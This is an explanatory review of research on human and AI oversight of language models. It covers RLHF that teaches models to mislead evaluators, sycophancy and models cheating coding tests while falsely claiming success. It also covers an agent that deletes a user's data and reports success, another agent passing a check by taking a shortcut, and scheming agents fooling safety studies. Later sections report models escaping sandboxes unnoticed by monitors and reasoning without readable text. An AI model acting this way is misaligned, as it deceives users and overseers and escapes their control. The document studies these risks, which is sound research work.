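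As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for being correct. Correctness went up, and the false approval rate rose much less. On the reading task, the explanations became unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading outputs.

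### A dispute about the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code behind the reading task. During training, the software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, which in 86–88% of cases left too little information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage. The language model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it, so persuasiveness was the main thing training could improve.

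Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and *reward hacking*, where a model earns a higher score without doing the task better, disappeared. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward hacking didn't return, at least in the sense of the score rising while accuracy falls. The original effect on the reading task seems fragile, and it's unclear exactly what it depends on.

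They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. The issue was milder in the programming task, where around 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique posted on LessWrong, adds that it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the programming result.

In a reply included in the same post, Wen's team stands by its claim and says that many companies also shorten texts in training. The team deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

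The point about hurried people is reasonable, since the experiment was meant to study overseers who can't check the source. But it doesn't justify shortening the passage for the model being trained, because an overseer's lack of time doesn't stop the model from reading the whole passage. The programming result is better supported, and the reading result now supports a narrower claim than the original one. Approval training can produce persuasive errors when the model can't find the right answer and the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it can make the model more accurate when the model can find the right answer and the reward favours it.

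That is reassuring for tasks well within a model's abilities, but less so for the tasks where people most want help, such as open research questions. On those, the model often doesn't know the answer and the overseer can't tell.

### Evidence from later models

A model can also learn to mislead when it does have the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a simulated shopping assistant. The customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has the product information, though sometimes the entry for that feature is missing. These are the results for Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024:

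| What the assistant knows about the feature | Says the product has it, before RLHF | Says the product has it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also asked the model the question in multiple-choice format and used the probabilities of its answers to estimate what it took to be true. They concluded that training had mainly made the model less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. But the training directly targeted customers' immediate satisfaction, before they found out what they had bought. Most developers also train for honesty and accuracy, so the effect may differ in size in commercial systems.

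The shopping assistant's false claims resemble *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites studies that found it in medical settings, political questions and theorem proving. Some forms become stronger after RLHF, possibly because people prefer answers that agree with them.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures from developers' own reports on two larger and more recent models, both from the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task.

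These figures fit the idea that models produce work that looks correct when a correct solution is impossible. They are weaker evidence about the effect of training on human approval, because developers often train coding models on automatic tests as well as people's ratings. They also count only the cheating that developers detected, so they can't show how often a human reviewer would have missed it.

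### What a model knows and what it reports

Liang and colleagues could tell that their assistant was misreporting because they had supplied the facts themselves. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, is about the harder case where only the AI system has the answer.

The report's central example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's doors and defences and chooses its plans by predicting what the cameras will show. The owners approve a plan if the predicted video shows the diamond safely in place. But a thief could take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system may have to represent the theft in its internal calculations, while the owners would see only the picture.

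An obvious solution is to train an extra component, which the report calls a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from the system's internal calculations. People would supply the right answers for cases they are sure about. The trouble is that two very different reporters could pass this training:

- A *direct translator* reports what the system knows about the diamond.
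- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly. They differ when the cameras fool people, and in those cases nobody can supply trustworthy labels. Wrong labels would lead training to favour the simulator. If the cameras fooled people in 2% of the training examples, the direct translator would agree with 98% of the labels and the human simulator with all of them.

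Lang and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved, though researchers have made some progress on simpler versions. According to Lang and Forré, earlier experiments showed that a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can sometimes predict whether a statement is true even while the model's output is false.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect flawed programs written by their own models, which had been trained with ordinary RLHF. The probe did little better than guessing, even after they tried to improve it. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its code.

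One possible explanation is that the sabotaging model in some sense represented its code as bad, while the RLHF model did not represent its program as wrong. If so, a better probe wouldn't have helped, because there was nothing for it to find. Eliciting hidden knowledge can correct misreporting, but many undetected errors may be convincing mistakes that the model doesn't represent as mistakes.

Researchers can test detection methods on models in which they have planted hidden behaviours. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model for others to practise on that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. Such models are useful because researchers know what there is to find, but success on them may not carry over to errors that arise by accident.

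### Convincing safety research that is wrong

Undetected errors matter more when the outputs people approve are about whether AI is safe. Some developers hope to use AI agents to automate more and more alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Each generation of agents would help show that the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could go catastrophically wrong even if none of the agents is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

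The research is supposed to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next agent isn't scheming. Their argument that this estimate could be badly overconfident runs roughly as follows:

1. The assessment depends on *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
2. Agents trained on that judgement will make errors that human reviewers tend to miss.
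3. Even when every single study is sound, people or agents can combine the studies wrongly.
4. Researchers can't count on later experience to correct these errors, because the error may come to light only after a dangerous system is in use.

The claim about hard-to-supervise tasks is convincing. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with planted flaws. They then have to judge how well the results apply to the real system. The probe that worked on planted sabotage but failed on ordinary errors is a small example of how that judgement can go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues also cite the luminiferous aether, an invisible medium for light waves that most nineteenth-century physicists believed in. This example shows that an entire field can be mistaken, although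 it doesn't show how often alignment researchers are.

Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, and any published paper contains whatever errors its reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues think the problem is worse for AI, partly because training selects for approval more strongly than a human career does. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. And they can produce so much work that reviewers have to rush.

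All of this is plausible reasoning rather than measurement. Better agents might make far fewer errors overall, even if the remaining ones are harder to spot, as in the example where the false approval rate quadrupled while the share of accepted outputs that were wrong halved. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research which has passed human review *could* contain more errors than human research, and they accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

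Suppose ten studies test whether a new agent is scheming. A safe agent passes all of them, while a scheming one has a 30% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, a scheming agent passes all ten only about six times in a million. Someone who began at even odds and saw the agent pass all ten would be practically certain that it is safe.

But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming agent pass every one. The probability that the agent is scheming is still about 9%, and running another ninety studies on the same assumption would leave it there. Human researchers also share assumptions, but copies of a single AI model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. A reviewer could check every study, find nothing wrong, and still accept a conclusion that is overconfident by a factor of thousands.

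The main point of dispute is the claim about later experience. Experiments eventually led physicists to abandon the aether, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. If AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, alignment researchers can learn from experience as people in other fields do. Developers have already caught plenty of bad behaviour in current models. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that people can catch it because those models are still weak, and that a more capable system may give no such warning. They acknowledge that people disagree about how dangerous misaligned superintelligence would be. Someone who expects failures to be gradual and reversible can accept the rest of the argument without being very worried.

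A plan that relies on a chain of assessments, with each generation of AI agents helping to assess the next, may be worrying. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 40%. A single mistake could also spoil the later assessments, because the scheming agent would help to write them.

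Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives to collecting more human approval. One is scalable oversight, though they doubt current methods of splitting up hard questions can handle correlated evidence. The other is to train agents on related tasks that people can check, and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before designing new ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests, and researchers who can't judge its new designs won't be able to tell.

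## Human reviewers as a safeguard in deployed systems

Companies increasingly deploy AI systems as agents, which take a goal from a user, plan the steps and carry them out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The usual safeguard is that the agent asks a person for permission before a risky step. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company assured users that they would always be in control because the system asks before "taking actions of consequence". How much control users have depends on what they know when the request arrives.

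### One approval from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get an old project running on a new laptop. The agent finds that files in the project's data folder clash with the new version of the software, so it adds a line to the setup script that clears the folder. It then asks for permission to run the script. The developer sees the command `python3 setup.py` and a one-line summary, "Install the project's dependencies". They have already approved thirty harmless requests that morning, and they approve this one within seconds. The script deletes the only copy of two years of measurements, and the agent reports success because the project now runs.

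Passi and Singh call the space between what a user asks for and what an agent does the *goal-plan-execution gap*. Here the developer loses information at every step:

| Step | What the developer doesn't know | What would help them refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The agent turns the goal into a plan | The agent has assumed that the old data is disposable | A list of the agent's assumptions |
| The agent turns the plan into an action | One line of the script deletes a folder | A list of the files that will disappear |
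| The agent turns the action into a request | The summary leaves out the deletion | A warning that nobody can undo it |
| The developer answers the request | This request differs from the thirty before it | Time to look, and a reason to |

The developer also has to remember that there is no backup, which the agent may have no way of knowing. In the example, the agent only has to summarise what it took to be the main point, without any intent to deceive.

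The command comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The paper uses it as an example of a request that looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 cases, users had switched on a mode that approves everything, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompts showed commands but not their effects on files. The study covers only cases where something went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often review works.

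Sometimes a reviewer cannot tell from any single request that it should be refused. An agent may have permission to read a customer list and to send email, but not to email the list to an outsider. To catch this, a reviewer has to know the recipient, the rule and what the agent read earlier. The conventional approval prompt in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval screens, omits the details of the action, the policy, the history and the cumulative consequences.

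### How often people approve what they should refuse

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 that overreached (40%). This is in the same range as Wen and colleagues' false approval rates for programs, although the tasks were very different. If an agent overreaches five times in one job, and the reviewer has an independent 40% chance of approving each action, the chance of stopping all five is about 8%.

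People can also set rules in advance, when they have time to think. Some participants in the same study did this, and in the initial randomised sample their rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case review did. That estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 40 points, and only 16 people in the sample wrote rules. Still, it is hard to write a rule against something you can't foresee an agent doing.

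In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they watch an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. Watching risky tasks more closely is sensible, but it only works when people recognise the risk, and a task like installing an old project can be risky without feeling that way.

### Automation bias

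*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can lead people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with help from AI. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

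Wrong AI advice can have a fairly small effect on human reviewers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI system's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), while right advice led them to correct a wrong one in another 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

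People may also make the opposite error and disregard correct automated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Rates of automation bias were 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups were significantly more likely to disregard correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Evidence of the bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did realistic tasks from their own field. Several of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry.

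This doesn't offer much reassurance about permission prompts. The medical experts and the people at the Military Academy gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they had something to compare it with. A person facing a permission prompt sees the agent's proposal first and often has no view of their own. The experts were also working in their own field, on material well within their comprehension. Someone clicking through an agent's requests in an unfamiliar programming language may have more in common with the hurried online workers.

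### Checking the work afterwards

Reviewers can avoid the time pressure by checking an agent's work after it has finished, as long as its mistakes are reversible. But the records are often too long to be useful. Passi and Singh describe researchers asking a system of five agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. A person could answer this with a list and a map, but the agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that takes half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

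Checking only the result is faster, but it can miss a bad method. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to stand in for the whole group. By chance that fly was close to average, so the numbers fell within the allowed margin and the agent passed the test. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

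The same laboratory had a better check for another task. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a graph of their positions one line should rise as the other falls. The lead researcher could see at a glance whether an analysis had gone badly wrong. The graph doesn't reveal every error, and can look fine even when every label is off by one video frame. But it is far more useful than the full log, and it works because somebody who understands flies chose what to display.

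Passi and Singh argue that oversight requires knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over its behaviour and the ability to intervene in time. In the agent systems they observed, developers put most effort into intervention, such as pause buttons and confirmation prompts, but a pause button is of little use if the reviewer can't tell when to press it.

### Whether oversight wears people down

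The problem may get worse with time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared in the rare emergencies when they must intervene.

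Some researchers expect human oversight of AI agents to decline in several ways. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention (approval fatigue). People who delegate their work lose the skills they need to judge it, and beginners may never acquire them. Developers may then treat careless approvals as evidence of success and train the next system on them, which rewards the convincing errors described in the previous section.

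The evidence for these claims is uneven. Approval fatigue is easy to believe because many users switch off the prompts altogether. The evidence that people lose skills comes more from studies of other kinds of automation, people's accounts of their own work, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how people's abilities change when they use agents at work.

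One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the plan unfolds. This difference explains why overseeing agents is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it. Their stronger reply is that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

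Suggested remedies include having reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, take compulsory breaks, or regularly do the task without AI. Employers could also make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the work. They could plant known errors, called canaries, and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Canaries are a good way to detect tiredness, but an organisation can plant only errors that someone there understands. A reviewer who catches every canary may still miss errors beyond anyone's comprehension.

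### When a safety argument depends on reviewers

AI companies also rely on human oversight when they argue that a model is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm through scheming even if it was misaligned. The argument assumed the company would oversee the model at least as well as it oversees its employees. To cause severe harm, the model would then need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and DeepMind's tests suggested it wasn't.

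Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, conclude that its reliance on human oversight is unjustified, for five reasons:

- DeepMind doesn't say who reviews what, or how quickly they could stop the model.
- Ordinary oversight of humans has failed to prevent severe harm before.
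- AI systems work faster than employees and produce more than people can review. Many copies can share one flaw, and some of their skills may exceed the reviewer's.
- Commercial pressure favours weaker oversight, and growing trust in AI reduces scrutiny.
- Reviewers suffer from automation bias and fatigue, and a model's outputs can manipulate them.

The reviewers' main example of ordinary oversight failing is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after deploying faulty code. Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for a severe financial loss. The CrowdStrike losses were large enough to count, and they happened because one bad change got past the normal controls without anyone needing to hide it.

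In one of DeepMind's own tests, current models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. Barrett and colleagues consider this a poor measure of stealth because it depends more on persuasion. But undetected persuasion is still a serious problem for anyone relying on human approval.

DeepMind had listed several of these weaknesses itself. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. They claim only that the argument doesn't rule out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not that the model will cause it.

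### When people depend on AI monitors

No company has enough people to review everything its agents do. Many therefore use a second AI system as a monitor, which blocks suspicious actions or refers them to a person. Reviewers can then focus on the cases that seem to need their attention, but they never see what the monitor misses.

In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published Taylor and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight*, which is based partly on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could become harder. In a summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI judges that existing methods largely work well for today's systems but depend on features that may not last. The most important is that models often reason in readable text, known as a *chain of thought*, which monitors can search for signs of trouble. Experts disagreed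 about whether developers will switch to models that reason without text, and about whether watching actions alone would be enough to prevent harm.

By December the institute was more worried. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning doesn't help if the model doesn't need to write it down.

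In another test, models tried to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

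OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models reason without a written chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

### What the law requires

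Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. The Act doesn't treat every AI agent as high-risk, and an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

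A person could plausibly meet these requirements in some jobs. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that marks possible bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist knows what bleeding looks like, can check the same scan and can overrule the tool. Someone supervising an agent through thousands of steps can still press stop, but can't watch for every anomaly or interpret every output. The requirement to stay alert to automation bias is also hard to meet, because people can know that their judgement is unreliable and still feel sure of it, as Kahneman did with the officer candidates.

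In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that Article 14 takes too simple a view of human involvement. They compare involvement to planning a car journey. A driver might only accept or reject a single route, might choose from several finished routes, or might help shape the route throughout. A prompt that offers only "approve" and "stop" gives the reviewer as little influence as the driver with a single route. Chiodo and colleagues think deeper involvement makes a system safer and easier to understand, but also makes responsibility harder to assign when something goes wrong.

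A company might formally comply with the law by appointing a reviewer who has no real chance of catching mistakes. Passi and Singh warn that such reviewers become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for failures they couldn't have prevented.

### Keeping people in charge

If reviewers are so unreliable, some decisions might be better left to AI. This became a public dispute in late 2026. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd"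 to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The best argument for delegation is that a human veto can make decisions worse. A reviewer who doesn't understand a proposal may reject a good one, as expert commentators might have rejected AlphaGo's move 37, or approve a bad one and make it seem more legitimate than it is. Human review makes an AI system's judgements more accurate on some tasks but not others.

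However, someone has to establish that the AI deserves power before handing it over, and people may get that judgement badly wrong. The idea that better alignment will make oversight obsolete relies on future advances that nobody has demonstrated, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. Besides contributing accuracy, people also decide what the system should be trying to achieve.

Amodei's distinction is useful here, but whether people can check a decision's results and reverse it matters more than the decision's size. People can compare a self-driving car's accident record with that of human drivers, and take the car off the road if it does worse. Nobody has a similar record for an AI system that governs a country, and people who gave one that power might not be able to take it back.

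## Testing an oversight method when the overseer cannot check the answer

To measure how often an overseer is wrong, someone else has to know the right answers. Wen and colleagues could calculate false approval rates because their tasks came with answer keys, but developers want scalable oversight mainly for work that has no answer key.

Researchers therefore test oversight methods on questions that somebody can answer and hide the answers from the overseer. They must then argue that the results carry over to questions nobody can answer.

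### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, a test in which the AI model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into an experimental procedure:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Cotra's example was medical advice.
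2. Non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model. They can question it, retrain it or use any oversight method they like, but they can't ask the experts or read what experts have written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the model is doing the task well.
4. The experts grade the result and compare it with what the model does under their own supervision.
5. Researchers improve the oversight method and try again.

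The non-experts represent anyone who will have to oversee a system more capable than they are. The experts don't help them until the end, because a real overseer would have no experts to turn to. The goal is a method that works the first time it is used, before anyone has graded its results.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which they replaced the experts with published answer keys and participants could only chat with the model. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time.

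| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method tried) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

This was encouraging in 2022, since people using an unreliable model did about ten points better than the model alone. But participants learned the right answer after every question, which a real overseer couldn't. The results also come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth person from each group for doing better alone than the model, because the experiment needed people who did worse.

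More worryingly, when the four participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues concluded that their method wasn't good enough for high-stakes use.

### Catching errors or filling gaps

A person and a model can score higher together than either does alone, even if the person catches none of the model's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions in an exam, and the model gets 60% right, both among those questions and among the rest. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. Once a better model correctly answers every question the person can, this strategy scores no higher than copying the model every time.

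Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspected that this strategy explained part of the 2022 result, and went back to the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. If cross-examination had been exposing the model's errors, one might have expected longer conversations to go better.

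People also talk longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that the conversations were useless. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gains. They found no such pattern for the story questions, where participants couldn't have known the answers in advance.

The story result is therefore better evidence of oversight. Participants told Bowman and colleagues that they asked the model for quotations and then searched the story for them. They were checking the model's claims against a source they could understand but had no time to read in full.

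### What people do when they can research the answer

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Few participants would know the answers, so they could gain little by filling gaps in the model's knowledge.

The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports a preliminary experiment in which 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. All of them chatted with the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Participants got 55% right before any help. Afterwards, those who had read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%. Neither group beat the model, which got three of the four questions (75%) right when asked directly.

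Still, participants gave the right answer 72 times when the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model had changed its mind during the chat and argued for the right answer. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. Those 40 cases are real oversight, but catching contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or lies competently.

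The main experiment gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. Each participant went through the same steps:

1. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right.
2. They read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model. They knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In fact, 36 of the 48 were right.
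3. They revised their estimate.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

A randomly chosen group also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. This group got 73% right, compared with 74% for the others and 75% for GPT-4 alone. The questions may have been poor, since experts thought only 39% of those written for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

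More importantly, when GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after researching it, though less so than when it was right. This happened even in a later wave of the experiment, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

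Finding nothing wrong with an answer can be a good reason to trust it more, depending on how likely the search was to find an error. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that a search never turns up evidence against a right answer. Finding nothing raises that chance to 94% if the search would expose 80% of wrong answers, but only to 79% if it would expose 20% of them. People working outside their comprehensible region have little idea how likely their search was to expose a wrong answer.

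If people judged their searches correctly, their average confidence in wrong answers would fall, because some searches would find the error. In the experiment, their average confidence rose, which suggests that participants overestimated how likely their searches were to find an error.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores were far more spread out. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, but we can't tell from a group of ten people who weren't randomly assigned.

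Recchia and colleagues stress that their results concern two simple methods and lay judges, and say little about scalable oversight in general.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Whether an oversight method looks successful depends on what it is compared with. Experiments on debate have often compared it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%, which is easy to beat.

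Outside the laboratory, an AI system normally gives the answer it considers best, and most of its answers may be right. Recchia and colleagues recommend using this arrangement, called *open consultancy*, as a baseline for testing oversight methods. In their experiment, always agreeing with GPT-4 would have scored 75%, so a method that brought judges to 70% would beat ordinary consultancy but do worse than always agreeing with the model. The researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

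But overall accuracy isn't a good measure of safety either. If a model gets 75 of 100 answers right, an overseer who always agrees with it also judges 75 correctly, but approves all 25 wrong answers, a false approval rate of 100%. Suppose an oversight method leads the overseer to reject 10 of the 25 wrong answers, but also 10 of the 75 right ones. The overseer still judges 75 answers correctly, but the false approval rate falls to 60%. If a bad approval could do irreversible harm while a bad rejection causes a delay, this is a large improvement in safety with no change in accuracy.

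It therefore makes sense to report results separately for the questions the AI gets wrong. In the preliminary experiment, people who had read arguments for both answers did better on those questions, although their overall advantage wasn't significant. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, so it needs repeating.

A judge can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. On a two-choice question, a guess is right half the time, and someone who rejects a flawed proof because of a step that is actually sound gets full credit. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets in which experts have marked or described errors in long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Some of the programming examples include an argument that correctly calls a program faulty but blames the wrong part. Researchers can use such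 examples to test whether a judge has found the actual flaw, which is better evidence than a correct verdict alone that the judge will cope with harder problems.

### Combining human and AI judgement

An overseer who is less accurate than an AI system can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. *Complementarity* means people and AI do better together than either does alone. It is hard to know whose answer to use.

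Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026) with more than 420 lay participants and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Participants and the model each answered questions on specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception, and gave a level of confidence for each answer. Because stated confidence can be misleading, the researchers used part of the data to adjust it to match how often answers at each level were right. They then tried several rules for choosing between the two answers. One used the human answer only if the model's adjusted confidence was low and the human's was high.

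The best rules scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The gain is about four questions out of 952, which Xu and colleagues say is too small for their study to detect reliably.

People did help on some kinds of question. They slightly outscored the model on one of the three deception sets, where they were good at noticing social manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats. In another set, they noticed warning signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. But on the deception questions the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right, so it could not be used to decide when to prefer the human's answer.

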